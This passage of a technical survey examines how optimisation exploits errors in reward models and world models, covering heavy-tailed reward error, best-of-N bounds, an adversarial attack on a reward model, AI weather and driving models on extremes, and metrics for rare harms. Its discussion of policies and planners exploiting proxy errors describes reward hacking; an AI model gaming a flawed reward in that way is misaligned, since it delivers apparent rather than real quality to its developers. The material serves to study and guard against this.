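In the example above, a reward over a million has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds 15 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. These outputs are no better than average, so true quality does not improve. With normal error, raising the average reward by 15 would require at least 56 nats. A second theorem shows that in the light-tailed case generally, a limit on KL also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit does.

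Kwa and colleagues extend the first result to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. They also study a developer who accepts any output with a reward above some threshold, which is similar to best-of-N sampling. If the error has a heavy enough tail compared with quality, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to the original model's average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. The table's two columns follow these patterns.

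The reassuring results assume that the error is independent of quality as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error depends on quality. Quality is standard normal. For outputs with quality between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and for all others it is zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet a reward above 6 is about a million times as likely to come from an output with quality between −1 and 1 as from one with quality above 6, and selecting for higher rewards never raises average quality above 1.

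The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale training that omits the KL penalty, in one case with rule-based rewards. The paper also points out that a KL limit only narrows the set of policies, and the developer still maximises the same flawed reward within that set.

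### How heavy the tails are in practice

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards from two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, and the OpenAssistant model's rewards looked roughly normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous, with a Hill estimate of about 0.20 in the extreme tail.

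Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also used an optimisation algorithm to search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequences it found had only modest rewards and were extremely improbable. A policy that produced the top sequence 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence against the exploits in the theorem, which achieve high average reward with little KL divergence, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

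Newer results match earlier ones for ordinary outputs but not for optimised outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, note that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They then trained a small language model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored highest (84.1) in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became clearly heavier than a normal distribution's. As the reward kept rising, a second reward model's score rose and then fell.

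The attack was somewhat artificial because it passed tokens directly to the reward model and left out the prompt, and the second reward model is an imperfect measure of quality. But the result shows that a high benchmark score and light tails on ordinary text do not rule out extreme errors elsewhere.

Overoptimisation can also happen without heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct responses got higher rewards on average, but the spread of rewards suggested that incorrect ones may outnumber them at the highest rewards. Suppose that half of all responses are correct and that rewards are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct responses, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. Correct and incorrect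 responses are then equally common above a reward of 3, but above 6 the incorrect ones are 110 times as common. The paper's theory, based on the tails of the two reward distributions, predicted the number of samples at which accuracy would peak before declining.

### Guarantees from average error and coverage

An average error can still support a guarantee if the developer limits how hard to optimise. Best-of-N sampling can return an output only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its original probability. Coverage is therefore at most N. If the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary outputs is ε², its mean squared error on selected outputs is at most Nε², and the average overestimate is at most

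√(N ε²)

This holds for any error with a finite mean square, however heavy its tail. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.01, the top-scoring of 100 outputs is overrated by at most 0.1 on average. With 10,000 outputs the limit is 1, which is the full range of the quality scale and so guarantees nothing.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine this limit with the benefit of drawing more outputs. They compare best-of-N with any better policy whose coverage is C, measured by its average probability ratio to the original model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of that policy by at most

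R·C/N + √(N ε²)

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term shrinks as N grows because a good output is more likely to be among the draws. The second grows because badly overrated outputs are too. Huang and colleagues also prove that for some reward models the loss really does grow like the second term, so the developer has to choose N carefully. Even with the best N, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε when C is moderate.

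Their alternative applies pessimism, the principle of distrusting high rewards where the model has little evidence. It samples each output with probability proportional to

π₀(y) · max(r(y) − λ, 0)

for some cutoff λ. The weight grows only in proportion to the reward, so no output becomes more than about R/β times as likely as before, where β is now the strength of the pessimism. Drawing more outputs makes the sampling more accurate without raising this limit. The guarantee therefore does not deteriorate as N grows.

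Huang and colleagues tested both methods with up to 8,192 sampled answers per problem. On a set of school maths problems, they used an OpenAssistant reward model of the same kind and size as the one Kwa and colleagues had found light-tailed. Best-of-N reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy by 12%, relative to a single random answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 4%. With a better reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 64% and pessimism by only 53%, even though the researchers had tuned β. Pessimism therefore improves accuracy less than best-of-N does when the reward model's highest scores are trustworthy.

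Capping the reward itself involves a similar trade-off. In the earlier example, suppose that the developer treats every reward above 2.5 as 2.5 and chooses at random among ties. For the output chosen from a million, this raises average quality from 0.06 to 1.41 if the error is heavy-tailed, but lowers it from 3.44 to 1.53 if the error is normal. Kwa and colleagues add that a cap can misstate the goal, because capping a trading system's rewards removes its incentive to seek the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

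Developers can also replace KL with a penalty that responds more strongly to large probability ratios. The policy that gained 15 units of reward with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats made some outputs 5 × 10¹³ times as likely, and its average probability ratio is about 5 × 10⁸. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of that average, or about 20. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the reward for a class of heavy-tailed distributions. The class excludes power laws, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a similar limit at order 2 whenever the reward has a finite variance, as it does here.

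The researchers tested the idea by raising a proxy reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This makes the tail much heavier but leaves every ranking, and therefore the reward model's accuracy, unchanged. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed during training. With Rényi penalties, it was much more stable. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty, because the researchers used the same β throughout and Rényi divergences of order above 1 are never smaller than KL. The experiment still shows that training results can change greatly while accuracy stays the same. The transformation would not affect best-of-N, which uses only the ranking.

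### Whether benchmarks predict results after training

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. Later results vary with the benchmark and with how developers use the reward model.

Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with average performance on tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions. The team also used 17 reward models to train language models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The benchmark identified the worst reward models, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results when their training matched the language model's. Best-of-16 is a mild test of the tail because it can make an output at most 16 times as likely,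 whereas PPO has no such built-in limit.

The choice of test questions also affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of using it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes 17 reward models used to train the same language model. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its benchmark predicts results from best-of-N and PPO better than other benchmarks do.

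A reward model can also choose the right response for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. Their accuracy only weakly predicted results after training, but a score that also checked the rationale had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one dataset. Ordinary accuracy may still be enough in robotics, where *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between reward accuracy on held-out simulated episodes and performance after reinforcement learning.

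Correlations can also be weak without any exploitation, because some reward models train language models slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the outputs that the language model usually produces. The paper's lower bound on training time grows as the variance of the reward to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the bound tenfold. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a language model more slowly than a much less accurate one. The variance also depends on the language model, so no ranking of reward models is right for every language model. Slow training wastes computing power, which is less dangerous than rewarding harmful outputs.

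These studies mostly measure success by average performance on downstream tasks. A high correlation helps a developer choose a useful reward model, but it does not bound the frequency of rare harmful outputs after training.

### Accuracy among the highest-scoring outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse which ranking errors do the most damage. They measure the true quality of an output by its percentile under the starting model, from 0 to 1, and assume that the reward model only rearranges these values. The best policy for a given KL penalty then has an average true quality of

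∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1

where q(u) is the true quality of outputs with reward u. The exponential gives the highest rewards by far the most weight. The KL divergence is the same for every such reward model, which makes the comparison fair.

With β = 0.1, which allows a KL divergence of 1.3 nats, optimising against a perfect reward model raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.900. Average quality reaches 0.898 with a reward model that reverses the order of the worst half of outputs, but only 0.595 with one that reverses the best half. Both flawed models rank 75% of random pairs correctly.

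The researchers also tested whether better information about top responses improves training. Their reward was a checklist of criteria for each prompt, which one language model wrote and another applied. Refining the checklists by comparing two responses from a strong model worked better than comparing two from a weaker one. With the stronger responses, the trained model won 36.8% of comparisons with a reference model on general prompts and 26.5% on medical prompts. With the weaker responses, it won 33.5% and 22.4%. Using four pairs of strong and varied responses raised the win rates to 39.7% and 34.4%.

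This supports the theory only indirectly, because the experiment varied the training examples, not the accuracy at each reward level. GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged the comparisons, although scores on a separate medical benchmark also improved. The theory leaves out errors that give equally good outputs different rewards, such as a preference for apologies. Still, the theory and the best-of-N example imply that overall accuracy gives too little weight to the outputs that optimisation will select.

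### What to report besides accuracy

The most useful addition is a curve of true quality against reward percentile. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that best-of-N depends on the reward model only through this curve. If Q(u) is the average true quality of outputs at percentile u, the expected quality of the selected output is

∫ N u^(N−1) Q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1

In the heavy-tailed example, Q rises to about 1.5 near the top 1% of rewards and then falls towards zero, so an evaluator who saw the curve would know to keep N small. The curve has to extend far enough into the tail, because the selected output comes from the top 3/N of the distribution about 95% of the time. It also has to use outputs from the language model the developer intends to optimise.

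An evaluator can also report the mean squared error, the range of possible rewards, and the largest N or probability ratio that the developer will allow. The coverage guarantees require these quantities, and accuracy cannot replace them. Preference data show only which response people preferred, so the evaluator also needs some direct ratings of quality to measure the squared error.

For reinforcement learning, the evaluator should track an independent measure of quality as the reward rises, and report where that measure peaks. Searching for outputs with extreme rewards can expose faults that random samples miss. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the Hill estimator to estimate the reward's tail for each prompt, then uses that estimate to decide how pessimistic the selection should be. The tail includes both quality and error, so a heavy tail does not prove that the reward model is wrong.

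The frequency of harmful outputs after optimisation needs to be measured separately. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) compares training methods that reached similar average rewards but had different probabilities of bad outputs.

A developer can measure that frequency directly by generating optimised outputs and having people check them. Suppose the developer plans to use best-of-1,000 sampling, which can make harmful outputs up to 1,000 times as common. If reviewers check randomly drawn outputs, they need about 100,000 clean ones to bound the harm rate after selection at 3%. If the developer instead runs the selection 100 times, which still requires generating 100,000 outputs, reviewers can establish the same bound by reading only the 100 winners, provided all of them are clean.

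## World models and events outside their training record

A planner that relies on a world model can exploit the model's errors, much as optimisation exploits a reward model's. Developers usually train a world model to predict the next state from the current state and an action, maximising the average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions. To look further ahead, the model takes its own prediction as the new starting point and predicts again, producing a sequence called a rollout.

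Errors can grow over a rollout. Suppose that each step adds an error of at most ε, and that the dynamics multiply any existing error by at most L. After k steps, the error is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

If ε is 0.01, the error bound after 50 steps is 0.1 when L is 0.9, 0.5 when L is 1, and 11.6 when L is 1.1. Models with the same one-step accuracy can therefore produce good or useless long forecasts. The bound also holds only if the one-step error stays below ε in every state the rollout reaches, while a test score gives only the average error over recorded states. Once a rollout drifts away from those states, each step can add a much larger error.

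Planning makes such drift more likely. In a common method, the planner simulates many candidate action sequences, carries out the first action of the one with the highest predicted reward, and plans again. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 looks better than every sound plan only because the model is wrong about it. A planner that compares 500 random candidates at each step will choose such a plan about 5% of the time, or about ten times in a 200-step episode.

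### Likelihood and control

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name "objective mismatch" to the problem that arises because developers train a model to maximise likelihood but use it to earn reward. They compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 models of half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but the researchers found no clear relationship when they measured likelihood on data that covered the whole range of states.

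They also took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. In the example they plotted, the planned actions looked similar except at one moment. Because they searched for this model deliberately, the result shows that such models exist but not that ordinary training produces them.

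As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues weighted states near the best known path more heavily in training. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Reward also fell when the training data stayed too close to that path, because the planner's random variations led to states the model had not learned. Weighting training towards successful paths can therefore make a model less useful for recovering from deviations. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable for a single fixed task but matters much more when the environment changes.

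### Legal turns and incoherent maps

One-step accuracy can also be high when a model has learned very little about its world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

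Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next turn on routes through Manhattan. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. They tested whether each model allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, as a model with a coherent map should. They also introduced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal ones.

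| Training routes | Legal next turns | Consistency after equivalent routes | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | about 100% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

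The three models performed similarly on the ordinary test but differently when the researchers added a few detours. The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes and found that it contained physically impossible streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so the number of errors alone did not explain the impossible streets.

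Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, changed the earlier diagnosis of the random-walk model when they examined its internal activations and found a largely faithful map. For 99.4% of intersections, they could read off exactly which moves were legal. When they activated the representation of an intersection and supplied a move, the representation of the correct next intersection increased the most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five largest increases for 93.3%.

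The model erred mainly when it lost track of its position on that map. The signal for the current intersection weakened late in a ride if the destination was still far away. Such states made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of a test with more distant destinations. In that test, 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. Strengthening the position signal made illegal moves much less likely. Beckmann and colleagues therefore explain an apparently incoherent world model as a failure on rare inputs. This diagnosis is more hopeful because developers can repair the tracking without teaching the model a new map, but a passenger would be misdirected either way.

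### What a weather model can learn from other storms

Weather forecasting is the best-documented test of world models on extremes, because researchers can compare forecasts with decades of observations and with strong physics-based models. Many AI weather models predict the state of the whole atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead at each step, so a ten-day forecast is a rollout of 20 to 40 steps.

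In the experiment by Sun and colleagues described at the start, the version of FourCastNet trained without strong tropical cyclones failed on Category 5 storms. When a forecast began after a storm had become stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken.

The model's training data still included equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but different physical processes drive those storms, and their winds relate to pressure differently. The researchers also trained versions without the strong storms of one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions forecast the missing basin's Category 5 storms much better than the version trained without strong tropical storms from any basin. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version without that basin's strong storms did about as well as the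 version trained on the full record. An event with no precedent in one region can therefore still resemble events from other regions in the training data.

### Records for heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models that each give a single forecast, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The study defined a record as a value beyond anything seen at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Counting each grid cell and time separately, it found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

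Across all land forecasts, GraphCast and Fuxi were more accurate than HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models were more accurate on wind at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, co-author Erich Fischer calls the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

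Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect forecaster. These AI models learn to minimise average error, so they predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. A model that correctly predicts the average will forecast 38°C. That forecast will be on average 3.1°C too low on days that break the record, and 4.7°C too low on days at least 2°C above it. Errors that grow with the margin above the record therefore do not prove that a model cannot extrapolate.

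To guard against the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases in which the forecast rather than the observation broke the record, and HRES still did better. But the ranking for temperature depends on which estimate of the actual weather the forecasts are compared with. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. For forecasts two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when measured against ERA5, the reconstruction used to train them, but HRES was best when measured against its own starting conditions. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both references, which makes the evidence that the AI models do worse on wind more convincing.

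*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of score matters. It compares HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, on forecasts from one to ten days ahead in 2022. The table converts the miss and false alarm rates into counts per 100 records that occurred.

| Model | Heat records forecast correctly | False alarms for heat records | Wind records forecast correctly | False alarms for wind records |
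|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 38 | 62 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 10 | 6 |

For every 100 heat records, HRES catches 26 more than Aurora and gives 88 more false alarms. HRES is the better choice if missing a record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For wind, the threshold is about two times. A score calculated only on observed records leaves out false alarms and so favours HRES. The AI models do better at longer lead times under a weighted squared error that penalises false alarms three times as heavily as misses of the same size.

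These counts describe the forecasts as issued. A user could catch more heat records with Aurora by also warning when its forecast comes within a degree or so of the record. Biegert and colleagues used the potential version of the twCRPS, which allows for such corrections, and found that no model was consistently best. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* used the same approach and found GraphCast and Fuxi the most informative about extremes in most settings.

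### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Probabilistic AI models can give a record some chance even when their average forecast stays below it. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022. With the threshold set at the existing record, the AI models' twCRPS two days ahead was 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the four were also better for wind, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse at two days.

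The researchers then moved the threshold beyond the record, measuring the distance in standard deviations of the local monthly extremes from year to year. At two standard deviations beyond the heat record, the AI models' advantage in two-day forecasts grew to 55–62%. This is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it seems, because only 28 observations were that hot and some may belong to the same heatwave. Much of the advantage also came from cases without such heat, because the physics-based ensemble predicted it 8.3 times as often as it occurred. WeatherNext 2, the operational version of FGN, predicted such heat only about two thirds as often as it occurred.

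The evidence for cold is stronger. Across the 203 observations at the same distance beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's average twCRPS was 0.38°C, compared with 0.74°C for the physics-based ensemble. For wind ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and another AI model lost their advantage at this distance.

In the study of record heat described earlier, Wessel and colleagues found a similar advantage on a finer grid. Three days ahead, FGN's Brier score for records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Across lead times, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN. Measured against weather stations, however, about half of records were hotter than every member of either AI ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one.

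In these comparisons, the gap has reversed for temperature records, but the peak winds of tropical cyclones remain a problem. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast located the strongest winds of 2025's cyclones more accurately than the physics-based ensemble, but underestimated their speed at short and intermediate lead times. The physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. One possible reason is that both AI models were first trained on ERA5, which itself underestimates cyclone winds. Later training on sharper data did not remove the bias.

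None of the tests of probabilistic models removed extremes from the training data, and Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. A Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release on the study by Zhang and colleagues (KIT, 2026) lists possible remedies, including adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining AI with physics-based models.

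### Driving models that rarely predict a crash

Driving records leave out dangerous outcomes for a different reason. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that human drivers resolve most conflicts before they become accidents, so almost every dangerous situation in the standard datasets ends safely. The researchers gave two video world models, Vista and GEM, a single frame from each of 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents, along with the path of the car carrying the camera. When the frame came from half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In the most common failure, the generated car left its given path, for example by stopping. In other failures, the gap between the vehicles never closed or the other vehicle vanished.

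A third model, which the researchers trained on a mixture of routine driving and accident videos, generated a collision in 86% of cases. Its scores on standard measures of video quality for routine driving were comparable to or better than those of the other two models, so these measures did not reveal the difference in collision rates.

The difference also affected decisions. In six trials, a research van approached a dummy pedestrian while a planner used each model to choose between continuing and braking. A human driver stayed in control of the van. After the dummy began to cross, the planner chose to brake in all 30 decisions with the new model but in only 30% with Vista. Before the crossing, it chose to brake unnecessarily in three of 30 decisions with the new model and in none with Vista.

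False alarms could still be a serious problem on ordinary roads. The new model generated a collision in 8% of 50 safe clips from the accident dataset and in at most 1% of 100 clips of routine driving. If one clip in 10,000 led to a real collision, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean about 116 false alarms for each collision predicted correctly. The tests are too small to show whether the actual rate is low enough.

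Errors also arise when a planner considers actions that no driver in the data took. *SAFER* (2026) notes that models trained on competent driving can fail to predict what would have happened after a different action. *HanoiWorld* (2026) notes that average errors on ordinary trajectories may not correlate with accident risk. It also notes that tests with a planner in control can expose compounding errors and cases where the planner exploits the model.

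### What each test could have revealed

A tail-weighted score would have revealed FourCastNet's failure, because the test years included enough Category 5 storms to tell the versions apart. But a tail-weighted score calculated on a log of safe driving would not have revealed the driving models' failure, because a model gets a better score by ruling out any extreme that is missing from the test data.

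Checking tail calibration shows the direction and size of an error that a weighted score can hide. In the comparison by Van Velthoven and colleagues, all four AI models beat the physics-based ensemble on extreme heat, but two of them predicted it more than twice as often as it occurred. The accident videos alone cannot support this check because every one ends in a collision, so a model that always generated a collision would appear perfectly calibrated. An evaluator would need a representative sample of traffic. If one clip in 10,000 showed a collision, collecting 100 collisions would take about a million clips.

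Withholding extremes from training tests extrapolation more directly, but it takes a lot of compute; Sun and colleagues trained 25 copies of FourCastNet. The evaluator also has to know which events to remove, and the result depends on which events remain in the training data, as Sun and colleagues found when they removed only one basin's storms. Even a model that could extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones might fail to predict an event with a different cause.

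None of these tests can measure accuracy on a kind of event that has never happened, because there is no outcome to score. Coverage is infinite for such an event, so the bound under distribution shift is uninformative too. Researchers can at least construct plausible examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of a forecast of Hurricane Fiona and produced a storm that followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, with a minimum pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. But the storm's development is itself a forecast, from a model that does not resolve the hurricane's core.

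An evaluator could run the same starting conditions through an independent physics-based model and see whether the forecasts agree. Agreement would be useful evidence, because the laws of physics still apply to storms that nobody has seen. No equivalent check exists for a driving model's predictions of how people will behave in a situation that has never occurred.

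## Risk predictors for very small probabilities of harm

Many safety systems need a classifier only to estimate the probability of a particular harmful event, such as a patient deteriorating, a car crashing or a chatbot giving a dangerous answer. When the event is rare, scores on the usual metrics hardly differ between a classifier that works and one that doesn't.

Suppose one case in 10,000 is harmful. A predictor that always outputs zero has a Brier score of 0.0001, because its squared error is 1 on each harmful case and 0 on the others. A more useful predictor gives 500 out of a million cases a probability of 10%, and 50 of those turn out to be harmful. It gives all the others about 0.005%, which is also correct. Reviewing the 500 riskiest cases, or one in 2,000, would find half of the harmful ones, but the Brier score improves only from 0.0001 to 0.000095.

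The log score completely separates the useful predictor from one that forecasts zero, because a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty when harm occurs. The useful predictor also scores better than one that gives every case the correct average probability of 0.01%. Its expected log penalty is 31% lower (0.00071 nats compared with 0.00102), while its expected Brier penalty is 5% lower.

### What accuracy, AUC and calibration error hide

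All three of these predictors are 99.99% accurate. None gives a probability of harm above 50%, so all three count as predicting "no harm" every time.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful case gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one. It averages over every possible alarm threshold, including many that would produce far too many false alarms, so it can be a poor guide for rare events even though it does not depend on how rare harm is. Suppose one predictor scores every harmful case just above 99% of the harmless ones. Another scores 98% of the harmful cases above all the harmless ones and the remaining 2% at random. Both have an AUC of 0.99. In a million cases with 100 harmful ones, the second predictor catches 98 with no false alarms, while the first produces about 10,000 false alarms before it catches any.

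Binned calibration error groups cases with similar forecasts, compares the average forecast in each group with the observed frequency, and averages the gaps. With ten equal bins, every forecast below 10% falls in the same bin. The predictor that always outputs zero has an error of 0.01 percentage points, which looks almost perfect. Errors can also cancel within the bin. If half of the cases have a risk of 0.019% and half have a risk of 0.001%, a model that swaps the two risks has a calibration error of zero, although every forecast is wrong by a factor of 19.

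### Recall, false alarms and the extremal dependence index

A more informative approach is to fix the false-alarm rate at a level people can handle and report recall, the share of harmful cases that the predictor catches. If the base rate is r, recall is h and the false-alarm rate among harmless cases is a, the share of alarms that are real is

rh / (rh + (1 − r)a)

As the driving example showed, a false-alarm rate of 1% is far too high when the base rate is one in 10,000. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01% and a recall of 90%, nearly half of the alarms are real. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be about as low as the base rate, and a predictor's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate may be a poor guide to its recall at such a low one.

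An evaluator can measure recall and the false-alarm rate on separate samples, because neither depends on how common harm is. This avoids waiting for harm to occur at its natural rate, but both samples must resemble the cases in deployment. With 100 harmful cases, the estimate of recall is uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points. By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 harmless cases without an alarm.

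Recall usually falls as an event becomes more extreme, and many measures of skill fall towards zero with it. Meteorologists therefore use the extremal dependence index, which compares the two rates on a logarithmic scale:

(ln a − ln h) / (ln a + ln h)

The index is zero for warnings issued at random. Suppose recall is 10% at a false-alarm rate of 1% for one event, and 1% at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% for a rarer event. The difference between recall and the false-alarm rate shrinks from 9 percentage points to about 1, but the index is one third in both cases because recall is still the square root of the false-alarm rate. The index therefore shows whether skill declines faster than the event's rarity would explain.

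The measured rates come from Biegert and colleagues' comparison of heat forecasts for 2022, described earlier. The table totals the misses and false alarms for every 100 records that occurred. The index also requires a base rate, set here at one in 1,000.

| Forecaster | Misses plus false alarms | Recall | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts a record | 100 | 0% | undefined |
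| HRES | 146 | 53% | 0.83 |
| Pangu-Weather | 100 | 18% | 0.67 |
| GraphCast | 100 | 30% | 0.74 |
| Aurora | 84 | 27% | 0.75 |

The physics-based HRES is less accurate than a forecaster who never predicts a record, and two of the AI models are only as accurate as that forecaster. But HRES scores best of the four models on the index, and it still scores better than Aurora at base rates of one in 100 and one in 10,000.

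The index does not settle which predictor to use, because it tends to favour forecasters who warn more often. HRES predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, while Aurora predicted only 0.4 times as many. A predictor that catches every harmful case scores a perfect 1 even if it flags half of the harmless ones. The driving model that generated a collision for 86% of real accidents would score 0.94 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even though its false alarms could far outnumber real collisions. An evaluator should therefore compare predictors that issue the same number of warnings, and report how many false alarms each produces alongside the index.

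### Estimating a failure rate too low to sample

Developers also need to know the probability that an AI system will misbehave on a random input. In the notation used at the start, this is Pr[C(M(x)) = 1]. The detector C is often a classifier of the kind just described, which has false alarms.

Even with a perfect detector, estimating a very small failure probability by random sampling takes many runs. For a failure with probability p, the relative standard error after n runs is about 1/√(np), so estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10% takes about 100 million runs. Three families of methods are designed to reduce this number.

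*Importance sampling* makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so.

1. Choose an altered distribution A under which failures are more likely than under the original distribution P.
2. Draw samples from A and check which ones fail.
3. Give each failure a weight of P(x)/A(x), and divide the total weight by the number of samples.

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million under P and 10% under A, and each failing case is 100,000 times as likely under A as under P. Out of 1,000 samples from A, about 100 fail, each with a weight of 0.00001. The estimate is one in a million, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Sampling from P would need about 110 million runs to be as precise.

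The estimate is correct on average as long as A gives every possible failure some probability, but it can still be far too low nearly every time. Suppose half of the failures are of a second kind that A produces with a probability of only one in a billion per sample. An evaluator who draws 1,000 samples will almost always miss them and report half of the true risk, with no sign in the results that anything is wrong. Once in a million runs, one of these failures will turn up with a weight of 500, and the estimate will jump to 50%.

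*Activation extrapolation* uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output.

1. Run the model on ordinary inputs and record the activations.
2. Fit a probability distribution to them.
3. Calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the failure.

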